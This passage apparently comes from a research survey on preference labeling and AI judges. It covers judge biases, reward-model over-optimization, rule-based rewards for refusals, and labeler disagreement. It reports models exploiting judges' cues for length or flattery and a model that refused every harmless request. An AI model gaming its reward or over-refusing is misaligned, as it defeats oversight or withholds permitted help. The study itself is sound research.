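The cues affected the stronger general-purpose models much less, but models trained specifically as judges were not always so resistant. Some verdicts would also have changed without any cue, because rewriting an answer can change a close verdict in either direction. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from a right verdict to a wrong one 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 1,087 and 118 times, which is much clearer evidence that the cues made its verdicts worse.

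A judge's ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem. Two of the reward models in the study were about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the cues overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. In the milk example, where the direct answer was better, a judge that favors confident answers would pick the right one, and a team that checked only such pairs would think the judge was following the guideline.

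Invented sources can also mislead AI judges, much as broken links misled Anthropic's crowdworkers. When Yin and colleagues added made-up citations to false answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 79% of the time and Gemma 4 chose it 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Telling a judge to ignore the cue

The obvious remedy is to forbid the cue in the judge's prompt. Yin and colleagues' standard prompt already told judges to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. In a second version, they named the cue and explained why it was misleading. For confident tone, for example, they told the judge not to penalise phrases like "I think" and to ignore how certain the author sounded. In a third version, the judge first made its choice with the standard prompt, then looked for signs that the cue had influenced it, and finally decided again. These are the results for Gemma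 4:

| Cue in the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning about the cue | Review of its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Confident tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Invented citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning helped with tone and citations but not with length or formatting. The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, were similar on length and formatting, with changes of about one percentage point or less in either direction. Reviewing the choice improved accuracy on all four cues for all three judges.

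Citations were the only one of these cues for which the warning worked better than the review with every judge. One question was what link between vaccination and autism a paper by Andrew Wakefield had confirmed. The judge chose an answer that cited the paper as documenting a link. Its review identified the paper as fraudulent but attributed the choice to the answer's relevance rather than its apparent authority, so the judge kept the wrong answer.

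Developers can write a specific warning only if they know which cue to expect. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test was 94.8%, only slightly above the 94.0% with the standard prompt. Naming length raised it to 98.6%. The questions had factually right or wrong answers, so the results may not carry over to essays or advice.

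Soumik tried more general changes to the prompt. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. These scores use the same kind of scale as the length scores. None of the prompts consistently reduced the preference for length. The nearest equivalent to these prompt changes for human labelers is the length budget in OpenAI's book-summary instructions, but OpenAI did not test its effect separately.

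### How training enlarges a small preference

A mild preference for a cue can have a large effect on a model trained to satisfy it. Developers usually train the model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training, as Ziegler and colleagues show, is:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

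Training can turn a slight preference among labelers into something the model does almost every time. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a longer or a shorter version of an answer, and the two are equally good, but labelers choose the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that matched the labelers exactly would score the longer version about 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the longer version becomes exp(2), or about seven, times as likely as the shorter one, so the trained model writes it 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final models, that rises to 98%.

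Real training may stop before this point. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' models fell well short of the ideal result after two million attempts, although further training closed most of the gap. But a real model can also go beyond the formula's two options by writing answers longer than any the labelers saw.

In the 2019 project, the model copied much more after training on 60,000 labels. The share of its summaries that began with the first three words of the text rose from 1.3% to 28.3% for Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles. For human-written summaries, the shares were 0.6% and 5.1%. The trained model avoided copying openings such as "hi" or "hello", but the original model did too, so it may not have learned this from the labels.

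In the 2020 project, the news summaries written by Stiennon and colleagues' larger model grew 38% longer during reinforcement learning, from an average of 127 characters to 175. Its Reddit summaries copied slightly less, with the share of word pairs they had in common with the original posts falling from 49% to 46%, but a smaller model's share rose from 49% to 53%. Better labels may have helped limit copying, but these models had also learned from human-written summaries first, and in 2019 a model that started the same way had copied much less too.

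The reward model can exaggerate a cue before this training begins. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve some summaries with small edits, then had other people compare the versions. According to the paper's appendix, when an edit made the summary longer, both the larger reward model and the people preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time and the larger reward model 66%. The smaller reward model responded to an odder cue, usually preferring summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a section of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice.

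Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar signs in a popular set of training data. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time, close to an even split. Yet reward models trained on the full dataset disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. Across the five features in the study, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

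A reward model's scores can become useless when another model is optimized too strongly for them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models with weaker and weaker penalties, so that each was optimized more strongly for the reward. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, even as the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model tended to give its highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

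These training experiments used human labels, but the formula works the same way whether the preferences come from people or an AI. An AI judge that is 80% likely to choose a flattering answer over an equally good neutral one would give the model a much stronger incentive to flatter than a group of people who split evenly. Clarke and Dietz's simulation of search systems built around an AI judge shows a related risk.

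### Correcting for the cue

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length after collecting the labels. They fitted a statistical model that predicted which summary people would prefer from which system wrote each one and how long each was:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality gap + b × log(length of A / length of B))))

The number b measures how much length matters. Setting the two lengths equal makes the logarithm zero and leaves only the quality gap. For example, if the quality gap is 0.62 and the length term adds 0.23, people prefer A 70% of the time, but the figure corrected for length is 65%. The correction for the paper's larger model was about this size, and its summaries still beat the human-written ones roughly 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a version trained only on human-written summaries.

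The correction cannot distinguish useful length from padding, so a longer summary that won because it included an important fact loses some of the credit it deserved. The correction also changes only the evaluation, so the trained model keeps writing longer summaries unless the developers adjust the reward too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward model's training data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. On average, its disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vague answers and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. Zhou and colleagues similarly trained AI judges on losing answers that contained misleading cues. They report that the judges became more resistant to such cues with little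 loss of general ability.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' method slightly increased the reward models' disagreement with people about lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and about flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did, so training them to favor both even less moved them further from human preferences. Whether that is an error depends on the guideline. A company that had told its labelers to ignore flattery might be happy with a reward model that favored it less than the labelers did.

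## Weighing criteria that conflict

Labelers can understand every criterion in a guideline and still choose an answer its writers would have rejected, because they weigh the criteria differently. Someone who prefers a lively but inaccurate summary may know that it is inaccurate and mind less than the writers do. In that case, the writers would have to explain how much accuracy matters compared with the other criteria, since a better definition of accuracy would not help.

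*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* argues that every label gives some criteria priority over others, whether or not the guidelines rank them. If labelers keep choosing helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has priority in practice. The labelers have misread the guidelines only if the guideline writers intended a different order.

Stiennon and colleagues told labelers that essence generally matters more than accuracy, but not how much more. In the wedding-dress comparison, four labelers chose summary A, which caught the essence but was inaccurate, and three chose summary B, which was accurate but missed the essence. Suppose all seven agreed that A was 2 points better on essence and 3 points worse on accuracy. A labeler who counted essence twice as much as accuracy would choose A (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), and one who counted it 1.2 times as much would choose B (1.2 × 2 − 3 = −0.6). Both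 would be following the instruction, because both gave essence more weight.

The researchers' own standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Summary A would mislead a reader about why the user was anxious, and summary B omits that the user was shopping for a dress. The researchers did not say which summary was better, so there is no basis for calling either group of labelers mistaken.

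They also picked this comparison from ten disputed ones because it showed the trade-off clearly. Many other disagreements in the project probably had less to do with how people weighed the criteria. Where three labelers judged the same pair, taking the most common label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise and not a shared difference in priorities.

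### Training with one ranking and testing with another

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Its researchers considered the second ranking closer to what they cared about. Using it in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later. They expected different applications to need different limits and worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocuous requests.

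The evaluation instructions still let a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes. Suppose a user asks how to stop a bicycle's brakes from squealing. Answer A explains step by step how to clean the wheel rims and adjust the angle of the brake pads, but says that pads last twice as long as they do. Answer B says, correctly, that the pads may be dirty or badly aligned and that a repair shop can fix them. A is much more helpful, and one wrong figure among a lot of good advice probably makes it only slightly less truthful. The stakes are harder to judge, because bicycle repair isn't among OpenAI's examples of high-stakes subjects, but worn-out pads can fail on a hill. Labelers will choose A unless they think that danger makes the subject high-stakes. Under the training instructions, they would probably have chosen A either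 way.

So InstructGPT learned from one guideline, and labelers tested it against another. Suppose the two guidelines lead to the same choice on 90% of prompts. A model that had learned the training guideline perfectly would satisfy the evaluation guideline 90% of the time. So would a model that had learned the evaluation guideline but made random mistakes on 10% of prompts. But on the prompts where the guidelines conflict, the first model would always violate the evaluation guideline, while the second would still satisfy it 90% of the time. A model can therefore look untruthful because it learned the training guideline well. Anyone who claims that a model follows its guideline needs to specify which version they mean and report results on the conflicting prompts separately.

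During the project, OpenAI also stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would use it. The researchers asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Narrower questions are easier to answer, but someone still has to combine the answers into an overall judgment.

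### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model answer the narrow questions and used a formula to combine the answers. They started with one policy that defined which requests were unsafe and another that specified the right type of reply. The model being trained should comply with harmless requests, refuse most unsafe ones briefly (a hard refusal), and decline more sympathetically when users talk about harming themselves (a soft refusal).

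The researchers then broke these policies into 21 *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's request or values. DeepMind had similarly split Sparrow's goals into rules, but relied on human raters to apply them.

For each proposition, a language model called the grader estimates the probability that the statement is true of a reply. This probability is a number between 0 and 1, written φ. The researchers also sorted replies into five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed", and calculated the probability of each class from the propositions. These class probabilities are further values of φ. Each φ has a weight, w, and the weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

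R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The researchers tried setting weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal reply, −1/3 for an unacceptable one (such as a refusal with a lecture) and −1 for one with disallowed content. If the grader gives a brief, polite refusal a 90% chance of being ideal and a 10% chance of being unacceptable, its rule score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.87. A refusal with a lecture, with those probabilities reversed, scores −0.20. The table adds invented scores from the reward model, which rates the bomb instructions highest because it was trained only on helpfulness. The last column uses weights ten times as large, which the researchers also tried.

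| Reply | R_rm | Rule score | R_total | R_total with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 9.17 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| Bomb instructions | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

With the smaller weights, the polite refusal wins, but the instructions still beat the lecture. The weights are in the right order but too small compared with the reward model's scores. Multiplying them by ten corrects the ranking.

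Mu and colleagues normally had a program find the weights. They generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with disallowed content. The policies already determined the right order, so nobody had to rank the replies. For each pair in which reply a should beat reply b, the program calculates a loss and adjusts the weights to reduce the average:

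loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the other. In the table, the lecture should score higher than the instructions but scores 0.3 lower, so the loss for that pair is 1.3. With the larger weights, all three pairs have a loss of zero. Fitting takes only a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

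The size of the weights also affected how the trained model behaved. A mid-sized model refused in the ideal style 3% of the time when trained with the smaller hand-set weights, 68% with the larger ones and 77% with fitted ones. Hand-set weights could make the model safer than fitted weights did, but the model then generally refused more harmless requests.

### How well the rules worked

The formula depends on the grader answering accurately. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 replies and tested graders of four sizes against these labels. Average accuracy rose with size, from 43.8%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4. The researchers had used the same labels to adjust the grader's prompts, so these figures may be slightly too high. The largest grader's accuracy also varied by proposition. It was 99.6% for whether a reply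 contained threatening language, but only 82.9% for whether it was a complete and accurate response, which is a much broader question.

The researchers then compared three ways of training a large model, with members of their own team judging the replies:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
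| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines safety and usefulness with equal weight, which is a choice. The model trained on human labels was the safest of the three. With a simple weighted average instead of F1, it would overtake the rule-based model if safety counted more than about 4.5 times as much as usefulness. Some companies might want that weighting for questions about weapons, though probably not for a general chatbot.

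The human labels also favored refusals more than anyone intended, and the first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. The labelers may have ranked every reply correctly, but the researchers had told them to collect varied replies to each prompt without saying how many replies to harmless requests should be refusals. Only a third of this data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety labels made up 1% of the training data, but the imbalance was enough to make the reward model score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

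The researchers added bad refusals to the data and retrained the model. The 91.7 in the table is for this corrected version, which still refused to explain the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises any unnecessary refusal the model produces during training, however rare they were in the earlier data.

### What splitting a policy leaves out

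Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that divides into clear, easily judged parts. It would be harder to use for essays, where a list of good features may miss whether the argument is coherent. They suggest using rules to enforce specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to judge qualities like overall coherence. For harmless requests, they similarly used rules to discourage refusals and relied mostly on the ordinary reward model to judge the quality of the answer.

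A proposition can also be simpler than the reason behind it. Under the rules for soft refusals, a reply is better if it does not provide resources such as web links. This would penalise a reply with the US hotline number that some labelers had favoured, but also one with a link to an international directory of crisis lines, which could help a user in any country. A grader that applied the proposition correctly could therefore mark down the more useful reply.

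The weights also depend on the type of reply the request calls for. An apology is required in a hard refusal but not when the model should comply. Each request must therefore be classified before the formula can be used. Mu and colleagues automated this step, and their classifications matched human ones for 85% of requests marked as harmless, 90% of those marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those marked for a soft refusal. If a harmless request is put in a refusal category, the formula rewards a well-written refusal, and adjusting the weights within that category won't fix the mistake.

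### The weights AI judges already have

Most AI judges receive a list of criteria and return one verdict without using a formula to weight each criterion, so researchers have to infer the weights from the judges' choices.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges compare answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and give an overall preference, without telling them how to rank the criteria. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are an imperfect measure of how much weight the judges gave each criterion, because models that write well also tend to be right more often, and a judge that likes an answer may give it high marks for everything.

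In a more direct test, the researchers changed one thing about a model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in every answer reduced the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the sarcasm affected whole answers and the error affected one fact. InstructGPT's labelers might also have penalised the sarcasm, because their instructions called for kindness and respect. But they also put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, and it is hard to see how a judge following those instructions could penalise a major error so lightly.

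More recent AI judges still weight criteria differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from 21 AI judges on about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. It calculated which weights best predicted each judge's overall choices from its verdicts on the attributes. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights were very similar when calculated from separate halves of the data, so these differences are unlikely to be noise.

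Cao and colleagues found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges compared two answers about a home workout. All 19 found answer B more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight all found answer A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better.

That figure may overstate how much differences in weighing matter. It counts only attributes on which each judge gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the answers swapped positions. When the researchers used only one reading of each pair, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so some of them were evidently disagreeing about the facts rather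 than about how much facts should count.

Naming criteria in a prompt gives its writer only limited control over how a judge weighs them. Cao and colleagues chose six attributes that predicted the labels in each dataset well. They either listed these attributes as a rubric or combined the judge's unchanged verdicts on each attribute using fitted weights. For Llama-4-Scout, agreement with the labels rose from 66.9% to 68.1% with the rubric and to 70.7% with fitted weights. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods worked about equally well. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement improved with the rubric even though its apparent weights moved slightly further from those that best matched the labels, so better agreement does not prove that a judge has adopted the prompt writer's priorities.

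*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that explicit criteria helped several Qwen3 models recognise that either of two answers could be the better one. But the models were less accurate when the criteria favoured the less popular answer, which the paper attributes to training that had taught them the crowd's general preferences.

### How the weights compare with people's

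Buyl and colleagues compared the priorities of AI judges and human labelers. They took the 15% to 20% of pairs on which their 21 principles conflicted and counted how often each principle prevailed over each of the others. They turned these results into a ranking, as chess ratings do with wins and losses. To compare two rankings, they measured the share of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and unrelated ones would score about 50%.

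| Compared with human labelers' overall preferences | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU's safety data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Reward models fine-tuned on the human labels | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |

The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a difference of 35% means that GPT-4o and the human labelers ordered about 74 pairs differently. The tasks may explain part of this gap, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had been looking for harm, whereas the researchers asked the AI judges only which answer was better.

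PKU's labelers labeled helpfulness and safety separately, which makes the second column easier to interpret. The priorities behind their overall preferences differed from those behind their helpfulness labels by 26% and from those behind their safety labels by 32%. The three AI judges were therefore closer to people's overall preferences than people's own safety labels were. GPT-4o determined which principles each answer satisfied, so all these results are better for comparing judges than for measuring anyone's priorities exactly.

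The reward models had mostly learned the labelers' priorities, but the models trained with them had not. Buyl and colleagues used RLHF to train a small Llama-3 model on Anthropic's data and then had it choose between answers. It differed from the human labelers by 69% before training and 71% afterwards. It may have learned to write answers that people preferred without learning to identify them, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained on a guideline can also judge by it.

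For some criteria, the gap between people and AI judges depends on the material. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that citations sometimes influenced people and AI judges in similar ways, but the two could differ in how they penalised inconsistent citations. The paper recommends letting AI judges open the cited documents, as a person could. An AI judge that seems to give little weight to accurate citations may sometimes just be unable to check them.

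### Equal weights in rubric-based training

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes existing rubric-based judges as typically giving every criterion the same weight. The number of items on each subject then determines how much that subject counts, even though equal weighting looks neutral. Suppose a rubric for a question about medication has one item for the correct dose and four for tone, length, layout and a closing summary. A well-presented answer with the wrong dose would score 4 out of 5, while an untidy answer with the right dose could score 1, so training would favour the dangerous answer.

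*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tries to prevent this by having a model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which matters more for the user's request. A program then converts the results into weights. The model repeats the comparisons if they are too inconsistent, for example if it ranks dose above tone, tone above length, and length above dose. It can also call two criteria equal if they overlap. Comparing pairs should be easier than assigning 20 weights at once, but the priorities are still the model's, so the rubric's author would need to review them.

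*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* addresses a different problem, that judges are more reliable on some criteria than others. A length limit, for example, is easier to check than tone. Giving unreliable verdicts less weight would make scores steadier, but it could also favor the criteria that are easiest to check, even if whoever wrote the rubric cares more about tone.

A judge's strictness can also change how much a criterion affects the score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when human experts thought a research plan had failed a rubric item, three AI judges nearly always agreed with them. When the experts thought a plan had satisfied the item, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, probably because they were less willing to accept partial fulfilment. If a judge fails almost every plan on the same item, that item barely affects which plan scores higher,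 and the model being trained learns little from it, no matter how much weight the rubric gives it.

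## Inconsistency and disagreement between judges

Some labelers disagree because they weigh criteria differently, and each will usually make the same choices again if shown the same pairs. Others change their choice when they see the same pair later the same day. Both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement rate. A clearer guideline can prevent only some of the disagreement, and the rate alone doesn't show how much.

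Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't answered my messages for a week. What should I do?" Answer A lists four ways to get in touch, and answer B mostly comforts the user. Under the guideline, judges must pick the more helpful answer. Ana picks A, then picks B when she sees the pair again an hour later, because neither answer had seemed clearly better. Ben and Carla disagree because Ben takes "helpful" to mean practical and Carla takes it to mean supportive. Dev and Elif both take it to mean practical, but Elif thinks an adult who wants silence is entitled to it, and marks A down for pressing the user to keep trying.

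Ana's changes of mind will partly average out if the company collects more labels. A better definition of "helpful" would lead Ben and Carla to agree, but no definition would settle how much the sister's wish for silence matters. The company has to decide that itself or accept that its labelers will disagree.

### Labelers who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets in which people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. Some people in PRISM had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

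The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause. In 25 cases, such as the greeting, there was little to have an opinion about. In 14, people could reasonably see the answer in two ways. The answer about Kanye, for instance, could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions do not show how many labels in the whole dataset are unreliable, because the researchers sorted only contradictory ratings.

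Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people can answer the same question inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work from 1964 in which people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, and on several issues their two answers were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

Wording can also change a rating. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like an engineer's goal, so the rater may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

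Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half to see whether inconsistency affects the final labels. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

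This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. On this measure, someone who gives 100 to every request about weapons looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones. That could help explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings. Some verdicts were also close enough to flip with almost any change of raters. According to the paper's appendix, keeping only the more consistent half changed 17 of the full pool's verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11.

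Labelers can also contradict themselves when the question changes form. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. The students chose between the two replies in one session and scored each reply from 1 to 5 in another. A student's choice matched the one implied by the same student's scores 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' choices matched each other (59%).

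Many of these mismatches were mild, because students could also express no preference. Students completely reversed their own choice on 12% of pairs, and two students chose opposite replies on 19%.

### What agreement rates can reveal

Agreement rates are hard to compare between projects, partly because some pairs are much harder to judge than others. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. The number of options also matters, since guessing produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

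| Project | Options | Between labelers | Labelers with researchers | Between researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| OpenAI, cheerful continuations, 2019 | 4 | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 2 | 73% | – | – |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 2 | – | 63% | – |

The researchers who judged Reddit summaries agreed with one another about equally well in both years, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between labelers rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Closer supervision in 2020 may have made the labelers' judgments more alike, but the researchers still found the task about as hard.

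The first row of the table is odd because labelers agreed with one another more than they agreed with researchers, although researchers agreed with one another most of all. Purely random mistakes would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Suppose one of the four summaries is best, a researcher picks it with probability a, and mistakes fall evenly on the other three. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

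a² + (1 − a)² / 3 = 0.61

This makes a about 0.77. The same formula puts a labeler's chance of picking the best summary, l, at about 0.65. If their mistakes are independent, a researcher and a labeler should agree with probability

a × l + (1 − a)(1 − l) / 3

which is between 52% and 53%. The appendix by Ziegler and colleagues reports 38%, which is well below that even with its margin of error. Something seems to have pushed the labelers towards the same choices and away from the researchers', as a shared misreading would. Their habit of checking for copied wording is the obvious candidate, though the figures cannot identify it. For cheerful continuations, the calculation predicts 47%, close enough to the reported 44% for random mistakes to be a sufficient explanation.

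This argument depends on the appendix's figure being right, but the paper's main text gives 46%. The main text's figures may come from the wrong row, because for both tasks they are identical to the appendix's figures for agreement between labelers. If the main text is correct, the gap on summaries shrinks from about 14 points to about 6, and there is much less evidence of a shared misreading.

The improvement that Stiennon and colleagues got from majority votes of three labelers, from 72% agreement with researchers to 77%, provides another test. If the researchers were always right and labelers made independent mistakes, the majority should have done better:

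0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

The missing four points could be a sign that labelers shared some mistakes. But the researchers were evidently not always right, since they agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Suppose each pair has a better summary, a researcher picks it with probability q and a labeler with probability p, everyone's mistakes are independent, and all pairs are equally hard. Then:

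q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q is about 0.84

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.72, so p is about 0.82

A majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher who also makes mistakes on only 78% of pairs. The observed figure was 77%. With the same values, two labelers would agree 71% of the time, and they actually agreed 72% of the time. Random mistakes by labelers and researchers are therefore almost enough to explain the results.

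The 73% comes from a different set of comparisons and has a margin of error of four points, but using 69% or 77% instead changes the prediction only to 77% or 79%. Some pairs are harder than others, which would probably lower the prediction a little further because a majority vote helps least on the hardest pairs. If researchers and labelers all misjudged the same summaries in the same way, these figures would look just as good, so the mistake would not show up in the calculation.

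InstructGPT's figures are another reason not to treat high agreement as proof of careful reading. Its screened labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty, but screening did not guarantee higher agreement.

### Unclear text or different values

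Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. Labelers disagreed substantially about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers identified ten causes, which they grouped under the task, the style of the answers, refusals and errors. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

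Length was the most common factor in disagreements, contributing to 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and errors in an answer to 14% and 24%, sometimes because one labeler had missed the error or thought it minor. A choice between two refusals contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref but none in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

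These categories describe how the answers differed, not necessarily why the labelers disagreed. Two people who disagree about a long answer may have different tastes, or the guideline may have been unclear about how much detail the company wanted. One way to check would be to add a sentence about length to the guideline and have the same people label the pairs again. If they then agreed, the original wording would have been at least partly responsible. The causes were also somewhat hard to identify. When three of the researchers independently classified the same 100 disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

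Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether certain items are ambiguous in themselves. They gave the students deliberately general instructions and left "quality" undefined so that people would interpret it for themselves. They then found the items in each format on which two students disagreed most, for example by giving the same reply a 1 and a 4. If the replies themselves caused the disagreement, the same ones should have been disputed in both formats, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. With only two students per item, chance affects which items end up in each set, so some of the mismatch is noise. Still, the low overlap is a reason to check how the question was put before blaming a disputed item.

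Repeating items doesn't reveal every kind of misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be consistent, as will one who always takes it to mean supportive. In the example about the sister, Ben and Carla would pass any repeat test, so a company that removed inconsistent labelers would remove Ana without fixing the misunderstanding.

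Some disagreements come from the user's question rather than the guideline. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, a labeler told to prefer the accurate answer could defend either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing one winner discards other valid answers. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge responses to 107 prompts. Three participants judged each prompt, marking each of its three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

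That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues describe cases in which a discarded response had a coherent local or practical justification. The experiment does at least show that asking "which response is better?" can force people to make a choice they wouldn't otherwise make.

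### AI judges and the order of the answers

It is easy to make an AI judge repeat its labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their models always choose the most probable of the permitted labels, so that the same prompt would produce the same label every time. But a label can be repeated every time and still be poorly supported. To test how stable a label is, a developer has to change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the answers or the phrasing of the prompt, which had a large effect in Bing's tests.

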